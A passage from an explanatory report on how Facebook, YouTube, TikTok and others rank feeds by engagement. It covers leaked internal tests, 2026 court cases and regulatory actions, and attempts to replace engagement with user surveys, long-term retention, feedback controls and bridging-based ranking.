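| Significant comment | 20 | 600 | 600 |
| **Total** | | **1,150** | **820** |

The political post loses 29% of its points. A family photo with 250 likes, 50 loves and 16 significant comments would drop only from 980 points to 830 and overtake it. With two fewer comments, the photo would stay behind. Most of the political post's remaining points come from comments, which earn the same number of points whether they are furious or kind.

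Angry reactions were also a small part of the total. According to a 2020 document, there were 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at 5 points each, they would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three reactions. Their weight mattered mainly for posts that attracted a lot of them. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that these posts were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises Merrill and Oremus's framing, and starts its own version of the story with engineers who had to give five new signals some weight.

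A click on the angry reaction was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg once told a user that people could use it to show they disliked something, but doing so led the system to show more posts of that kind.

According to the documents, after Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This suggests that Facebook could have made the change earlier without losing much user activity. However, at about the same time, the company adjusted other weights and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. The reported improvement may not be due to the angry reaction's new weight alone.

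### What staff learned about publishers and parties

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best on its platform. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were significant, at 30 points each, they would have earned 144,000 points even with the 0.3 multiplier for comments between strangers. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

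Peretti was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative. This correlation does not show that either caused the other, since upsetting news could attract both clicks and negative comments, but a publisher looking for traffic would have the same incentive either way.

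Political parties told Facebook that its new ranking had led them to change what they posted. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents were the most effective posts, and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These accounts are the best evidence in the documents that a new objective can change what people produce, an effect that short user experiments miss. But they are the parties' own estimates, and parties that have become more negative have a reason to blame an algorithm. Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence, which may have contributed to the attacks there.

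The change also had benefits. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Tests in August 2018 indicated that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but according to a 2019 note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the feed rose. Both could be right, since the measures and dates differ. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

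### Why Facebook refused some fixes

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. This part ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore appear high in someone's feed because strangers were likely to argue about it.

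In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced this component for political and health posts, and the company made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it. After meeting Zuckerberg that April, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

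The memo is good evidence of why the proposal stalled, though it is Stepanov's account of the meeting rather than a transcript. It also shows a weakness in using the same metric to rank posts and to approve changes. If a harmful post earns many points, a fix that hides it will lower the metric and appear in the test results as a loss.

Other attempts to limit bad posts failed because ranking scores had no upper limit. Facebook's usual penalty was to halve a post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few posts could reach a billion, and half of that was still enough for the top of the feed. One cause of high scores was the weight on live video, which could be as much as 600 times the normal level because Facebook wanted people to use the feature. The company capped the weight at 60 times the normal level after the attack on the US Capitol in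 January 2021.

### Facebook's reply, and the gaps in the leak

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is true, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that the change rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, accepted that people would exploit any optimised system and said the integrity team existed to deal with that. A spokeswoman added that Facebook had tested MSI three times before launch and that the feed had already used likes, comments and shares.

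Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) of "cherry-picking" quotations to make complicated questions look as if they had one right answer. He argued that some proposals do not go ahead because their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. This is a fair point about leaked documents, because people usually describe the benefits of a rejected proposal in more detail than its drawbacks when they write it. Facebook could have addressed the problem by publishing the full tests. Clegg does not discuss the weights in his reply.

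*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) includes 37 files about ranking but leaves out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. Some of the files are essays. In one, an employee argues that ranking discourages personal sharing because there is almost no downside to having friends you don't care about when their posts seldom appear. Other employees disagreed in the comments, but a reader who saw only the essay could easily mistake it for the company's view.

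### YouTube's watch-time years

The comparable account of YouTube, Mark Bergen's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bloomberg, April 2019), relies mostly on interviews with more than twenty current and recent employees. They said the company put off changes to its recommender while it pursued its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day.

Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer, said that in 2016 he had proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The company declined at the time and announced a similar policy in January 2019. Another employee grouped "alt-right" channels into an experimental category and found that its engagement rivalled that of music, sport and games.

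Bergen also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected a YouTube plan to reward engagement more strongly, because he thought it could make filter bubbles worse. The plan would have paid creators according to engagement, including on videos without advertisements.

YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman said the company had spent the previous two years working on its content problems, and that since 2017 its recommendations had used a measure of "responsibility" that included viewer surveys. The interviews are weaker evidence of what YouTube tested than Facebook's memos are of what Facebook tested, because they include no experimental results and people may remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. The interviews also can't establish how often the recommender led viewers to extreme videos, which the usage logs and bot studies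 address more directly.

### TikTok's formula and its measures of habit

Ben Smith's *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, published by the New York Times in December 2021, describes a document that TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote for colleagues without technical training. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. The document gives a simplified ranking score:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

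P is the predicted probability of an action, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok assigns to that outcome. Smith does not report these values, so readers can't tell from the formula alone how much TikTok favoured viewing time over likes.

The document is clearer about the company's goal of adding daily users. TikTok pursued this goal through two measures: whether people came back and how long they stayed. This structure is much like that of YouTube's and Twitter's rankers, and nothing in the formula is unusual for the industry.

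In October 2024, thirteen states and the District of Columbia sued TikTok over harm to young people. Kentucky's complaint contained poorly redacted passages, which the public radio reporters Bobby Allyn, Sylvia Goodman and Dara Kerr published in *TikTok executives knew about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024). According to the complaint, TikTok had determined that people form a habit after watching 260 videos. Some videos last only eight seconds, so the state calculated that a child could watch that many in under 35 minutes.

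The 35-minute figure assumes that every video is about as short as possible. The 260-video threshold marks a habit and is not a medical test for addiction, and many people who reach it may have liked the app from the start. TikTok's own research was more worrying because it linked compulsive use to poorer memory, less empathy and more anxiety, among other problems, though a correlation can't show which came first.

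The complaint also describes a test of a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. Average daily use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. The tool was added on top of the recommender, so its small effect is little evidence of what a different ranking would do.

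TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context, and that the company had voluntarily introduced protections such as default time limits for teenagers.

### The California and New Mexico trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of the personal injury cases to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had led to addictive use and contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors found both companies had been negligent in designing and running their services and had failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. It deliberated for nine days and was not unanimous.

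The case was mainly about features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that Kaley's lawyers focused on design to get around Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects companies from liability for what their users post. The verdict is therefore a finding about how two products affected one person, and includes no separate finding on whether ranking by engagement harmed her. The judge refused to overturn it in June, and Meta appealed in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube also appealed. Meta maintains that nobody can attribute a teenager's mental health to a single app, while Google says that YouTube is a streaming service rather than social media.

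New Mexico's case against Meta had two stages. In the first, also in March, a jury found that the company had broken consumer protection law, partly by misrepresenting how safe its services were for young people. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. Meta's public statements were central to this stage, so the penalty does not measure harm caused by ranking.

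In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community's health or safety. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that he compared the harm to pollution spreading beyond a factory. In August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treating young people, which brought the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal.

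This ruling deals more directly with the recommender. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the judge agreed that addictive algorithms were part of the nuisance, along with an environment that helped predators contact children. But he concluded that Section 230 and constitutional free speech protections prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. His order included a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, an average of three hours a day, as well as fewer notifications and hidden like counts.

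He also declined to order stricter age checks, because a 1998 law on children's privacy stopped him from making Meta collect the necessary data. ConsumerAffairs lists age verification among the ruling's reforms, but KANW quotes the judge explaining why he couldn't require it. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal that order too.

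### Settlements and the documents they keep private

Meta settled with most of the states in August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives the number as 47. Later reports put the settlement at up to $18 billion or slightly more. According to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

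*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to daily time limits and pauses for children, a ban on push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks, and limits on like counts. Meta also promised controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, which would affect what the recommender can show. None of the reported terms requires Meta to rank the remaining posts by something other than engagement.

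The second Los Angeles trial ended before opening statements. Meta settled with the last of its two teenage plaintiffs on October 30, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026), and Snap settled on November 2. Settlements spare executives from testifying and can keep internal documents out of public view. They are not admissions of harm, and a company facing thousands of claims may settle even if it expects to win some of them. About 9,800 injury cases are pending against the four largest companies, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

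### The European Commission's proceedings

European regulators can address ranking more directly. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems. The European Commission, which enforces the act, opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024. Both proceedings cover addictive design and, separately, the protection of minors and age checks.

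A related case about TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app, ended quickly. TikTok Lite gave users points for watching and liking videos, and users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the European Union. The scheme was separate from the recommender, so withdrawing it did not change how videos were ranked.

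In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It also said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its existing time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. Its suggested remedies included disabling endless scrolling over time, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender.

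The Commission assessed these features together, so its findings don't isolate the effect of the ranking objective. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them. Because they are preliminary, TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

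## Surveys of users, and attempts to replace engagement as the objective

A company that wants to rank posts by something other than engagement needs another quantity to predict, and the most direct way to get one is to ask people. Facebook was surveying users about viral posts by 2015 (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, 2015). In 2019 it announced that it would favour links it predicted people would find worth their time (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, 2019). It extended the change to photos and videos that August.

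*Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) describes further survey questions, such as whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted to see more or less about a topic. Gupta argues that likes and comments record an immediate reaction, while a survey gives a fuller picture of what people value.

### From an answer to a ranking score

Like YouTube with its star-rating survey, other services ask a small sample of viewers and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. They then add the predictions to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's formula:

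score = Σ weight × P(survey answer) + other predictions

The other predictions include the chances that a viewer will like the video or follow its creator. TikTok asks some viewers whether they liked a video and others whether it is suitable for the platform. Viewers who say it is unsuitable can give a reason, such as violence or spam. Each answer has its own weight.

Suppose two videos score 1.00 and 0.90 on the other predictions, and the chances that the viewer would call them unsuitable are 20% and 5%. With a weight of −1 on that chance, the scores become 0.80 and 0.85, so the second video ranks higher. With a weight of −0.5, they become 0.90 and 0.875, so the first still ranks higher. A company can therefore predict its users' answers perfectly and still rank almost entirely by engagement if it gives those predictions little weight.

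### Few answers, and not from everyone

The short-video company Kuaishou attaches a question to about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of those questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

In ordinary training, records of clicks and watch time would outweigh the few survey answers. Kuaishou therefore uses a small, separate set of parameters to learn from the survey. The main ranking network can use the output of this part but cannot alter it. An extra term in the training loss pushes the main network to rank videos that viewers found satisfying above those they did not.

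People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. TikTok trains a second model to estimate each viewer's chance of answering, and gives each answer a weight of one divided by that chance. The table applies this to an invented survey of 1,000 people.

| Group | People asked | Chance of answering | Answers | Said they liked the video | Weight per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
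| Eager | 500 | 10% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Reluctant | 500 | 1% | 5 | 4 | 100 |

Without weights, 24 of the 55 people who answered liked the video, or 44%. With weights, the estimate is (20 × 10 + 4 × 100) / 1,000, or 60%. The weighted estimate is right if those who answered resemble the rest of their group. But only five reluctant people answered, so a different answer from one of them would have moved the estimate by 10 percentage points.

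The correction fails if people's opinions affect whether they answer, as they did when LaunchCast's listeners chose which songs to rate. The timing of the question matters too. Kuaishou asks only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no opinions on videos that viewers leave almost immediately.

### Flattering answers and survey habits

Some people give survey answers that make them look good. Someone who watches celebrity gossip every evening might say that only the documentaries were worth their time. They could be trying to impress, or they could believe this on reflection but watch gossip on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Comparing their answer with their viewing wouldn't show which explanation is right.

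The wording of a survey question also changes the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, including representatives of seven large platforms. Several participants had found significant differences between asking users whether a post made them angry and whether it would make people angry. Several also said that it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low standard, so asking about it does little to separate very good posts from passable ones. YouTube once used options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", four of which were favourable.

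A model can learn how people use the survey's scale instead of what they value. For example, one video's viewers might say they are satisfied with 90% of what they watch, but only 85% are satisfied with that video. Another video's viewers might usually be satisfied 40% of the time, but 55% are satisfied with it. The raw answers favour the first video, although its viewers liked it less than usual. Comparing two answers from the same person would remove this bias, but there are so few responses that such pairs are rare.

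TikTok's model may have this problem. Yu and colleagues found that the three most important inputs for personalising its predictions were language, region and device. These describe the viewer rather than the video, though they could reflect real differences in taste.

Even a well-designed survey model predicts individual answers poorly. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a video matches a viewer's interests. When it predicted a match, viewers agreed 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules. Weak predictions can still help, since a ranker chooses from many videos and only needs to improve the average choice.

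### Results of the companies' live tests

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the most recent of these systems, in which Meta asks people how likely they are to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they have just seen. The table compares the system's A/B test with three others.

| System | Question | Change in survey answers | Change in use | Change in complaints or violations |
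| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | Is this video suitable? | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | – | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| Kuaishou, two parts of the service | Are you satisfied with this video? | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | – |
| Facebook Reels | Does this video match your interests? | High ratings +5.4% | Total engagement +5.2% | Integrity violations −0.34% |
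| Meta, return question | Will you return for more posts like this? | – | Sessions per user +0.03% | Reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% |

The improvement in survey answers is the weakest evidence of benefit, because the companies trained the systems to produce it. The falls in reports and dislikes are stronger evidence, since people complain without being asked. Meta's gain in sessions has a margin of error of 0.026%, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

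Usage rose in all three tests with reported usage figures. This may be because surveys reveal things people want that clicks don't. But companies also have little reason to release or write about a version that reduces visits. Kuaishou's test lasted seven days and the test of the return question lasted 14, both too short to show whether people remained more satisfied.

Meta uses the predicted answer to the return question only when the model is fairly confident. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and a penalty that grows with the shortfall if it is below 0.38. With an invented bonus of 0.2 and penalty rate of 0.5, a video with a starting score of 1 would rise to 1.2 at a prediction of 0.80, stay at 1 at 0.60 and fall to 0.9 at 0.18.

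Bakhshi and colleagues also tested which survey questions help predict whether someone will come back the next day, using about 199,000 answers from 18 countries. A model without survey answers was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers to the return question raised its accuracy to 83.0%. Accuracy stayed at 78.0% with the "worth your time" question. It was 78.2% with the interest question, a difference that was not significant.

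This makes the return question attractive to Meta but also a doubtful alternative to engagement, because the question asks almost directly about the company's goal. Somebody who expects to return because they can't stop would answer "very likely". A video that taught someone to mend a tap could be well worth their time but give them no reason to come back.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

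In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Facebook's staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down the feed.

People then saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. The team tried again and demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved this version.

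A weaker demotion can leave a post in the same place, as halving the score did for some of Facebook's highest-scoring posts.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no decision-making authority. His first point doesn't contradict the internal summary, according to which the loss of sessions led the team to try something else. That loss could have ruled out the stronger version without being the only consideration.

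The survey was not entirely independent of Facebook's own judgement either. Cunningham and colleagues cite former employees' claim that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A company can experiment with wording until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. Answers may also follow party lines, since a partisan might call an accurate report of a scandal on their own side bad for the world.

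In a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12% when Facebook included predicted answers to the "worth your time" survey question in its ranking of political content.

### Quality, notifications and long tests

Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people on a service than chronological order. Several platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed and seen lower retention among them for months or years. But participants reported that the posts with the highest predicted engagement were often low quality, as measured by paid raters or by classifiers for things like spam. They generally believed that giving quality some weight in the ranking raised long-term retention.

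Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. After a month, they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube had a similar result when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A launch test typically runs for one or two weeks, so it would probably have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

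Facebook saw the same pattern with notifications. Its data scientists kept an experiment with fewer notifications running for a year because they thought more satisfied people would eventually use the service more, according to a post of theirs quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Usage slowly recovered, and by the end the people who got only a few notifications were using Facebook more.

Instagram reduced notifications by estimating how much each one changed what a person did. For example, one person might open the app on 80% of days with a notification and 78% of days without one, while another might open it on 30% of days with one and 20% without. A model that predicts clicks would favour sending notifications to the first person, although a notification sent to the second adds five times as many visits. Meta (2022) reports that this approach substantially reduced the number of notifications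 without a decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that sent fewer and more varied notifications and achieved higher engagement rates. A service can raise its engagement rate by dropping the notifications people were least likely to open, even if total engagement does not increase.

These results support longer tests, but engagement remained the company's goal, because success still meant more use. Netflix's proxy rewards and Spotify's podcast score are meant to predict such long-term effects without waiting for them.

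A company could instead ask people about their lives in general, but ranking changes seldom affect the answers enough to detect. To study its "meaningful social interactions" change, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. One platform at the workshop advised choosing a narrow problem. A platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but raising teenagers' general well-being is much harder.

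### Feedback buttons and written requests

Users can also tell a recommender what to change. In a study for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons and published the results as *Does This Button Work?*. They recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension, RegretsReporter. Between December 2021 and June 2022, they collected more than half a billion recommendations, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022).

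The extension gave volunteers a button for rejecting a video. Clicking it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as "Dislike", except in a randomly chosen control group, where it sent nothing. The researchers measured how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos. Screen Rant reports that, compared with the control group, "Dislike" reduced unwanted recommendations by 12% and "Don't recommend channel" reduced them by 43%.

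YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood its controls. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, the company said the buttons apply to a single video or channel and do not block a whole topic. A spokeswoman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* added that filtering out topics or viewpoints could create echo chambers.

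This is a reasonable defence of "Don't recommend channel", because similar videos from other channels would have counted against it, but a weaker one of "Dislike", which many people presumably click to see fewer videos of that kind. Volunteers who install RegretsReporter may be unusually dissatisfied, but they were assigned to groups at random, so their dissatisfaction does not explain the differences between the groups.

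Many people don't know which controls exist. In a survey of 274 people, adjusted to match adult American YouTube users, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 94% knew about "Dislike" but almost 44% did not know about "Not interested". On most platforms at the workshop, only a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

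Even rare complaints can improve the ranking for everyone if a model learns to predict them. In 2022 Facebook tested a model trained partly on clicks on the X that hides a post. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

Newer controls accept requests in ordinary language. In December 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which shows people the topics it associates with them and lets them type in others they want more or less of. Threads, also owned by Meta, followed in early 2026 with Dear Algo, which lets people write a post asking for a temporary change to their feed. People can be more specific in writing than with a button, for example by asking for fewer videos of war but not less news.

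There is little public evidence on whether these tools change what people see or how satisfied they are. Cunningham and colleagues identified two likely difficulties in 2024. Few people use simple buttons, so even fewer may write full sentences, and the system needs enough information about each post to follow the request. A service could also follow a written request without replacing its ranking objective, for example by removing the war videos and still ordering everything else by watch time.

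A test like Mozilla's could measure the effect by acting on some people's requests at once and delaying others.

### Agreement across groups, and the weakness of each target

Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, favours posts that get positive responses from people who usually disagree. Suppose 80% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers like one post, while 40% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post gets more likes, from 45% of all readers compared with 40%. Multiplying the two groups' rates gives 0.08 for the first post and 0.16 for the second, so a ranking based on the product puts the second post on top.

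An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used a similar principle to select user-written notes correcting misleading posts, and its researchers found that the selected notes scored higher for helpfulness and correcting false information. The Facebook result is a correlation, and choosing a correction is easier than ordering a whole feed.

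| Objective | Best result | How it could go wrong as a target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated preferences | Less anger and political hostility in the Twitter experiment | People get posts that flatter them or their own side |
| Long-term retention | More use of Facebook after a year of fewer notifications | The service builds habits that people would rather not have |
| Agreement across groups | More respectful comments on Facebook | Bland posts beat accurate ones that one side dislikes |
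| Direct user control | 8–10% less viral inflammatory content on Facebook | The company hides the button, or organised groups use it against opponents |

Of the proposed replacements for engagement, retention is the most similar to it, and TikTok was already pursuing retention in 2021. Under a retention target, a compulsive user's return counts as a success.

Some users already misuse controls in organised ways. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that some Twitter users reported posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms respond by limiting how much such reports can affect the ranking, or by giving more weight to reports from users who have proved trustworthy.
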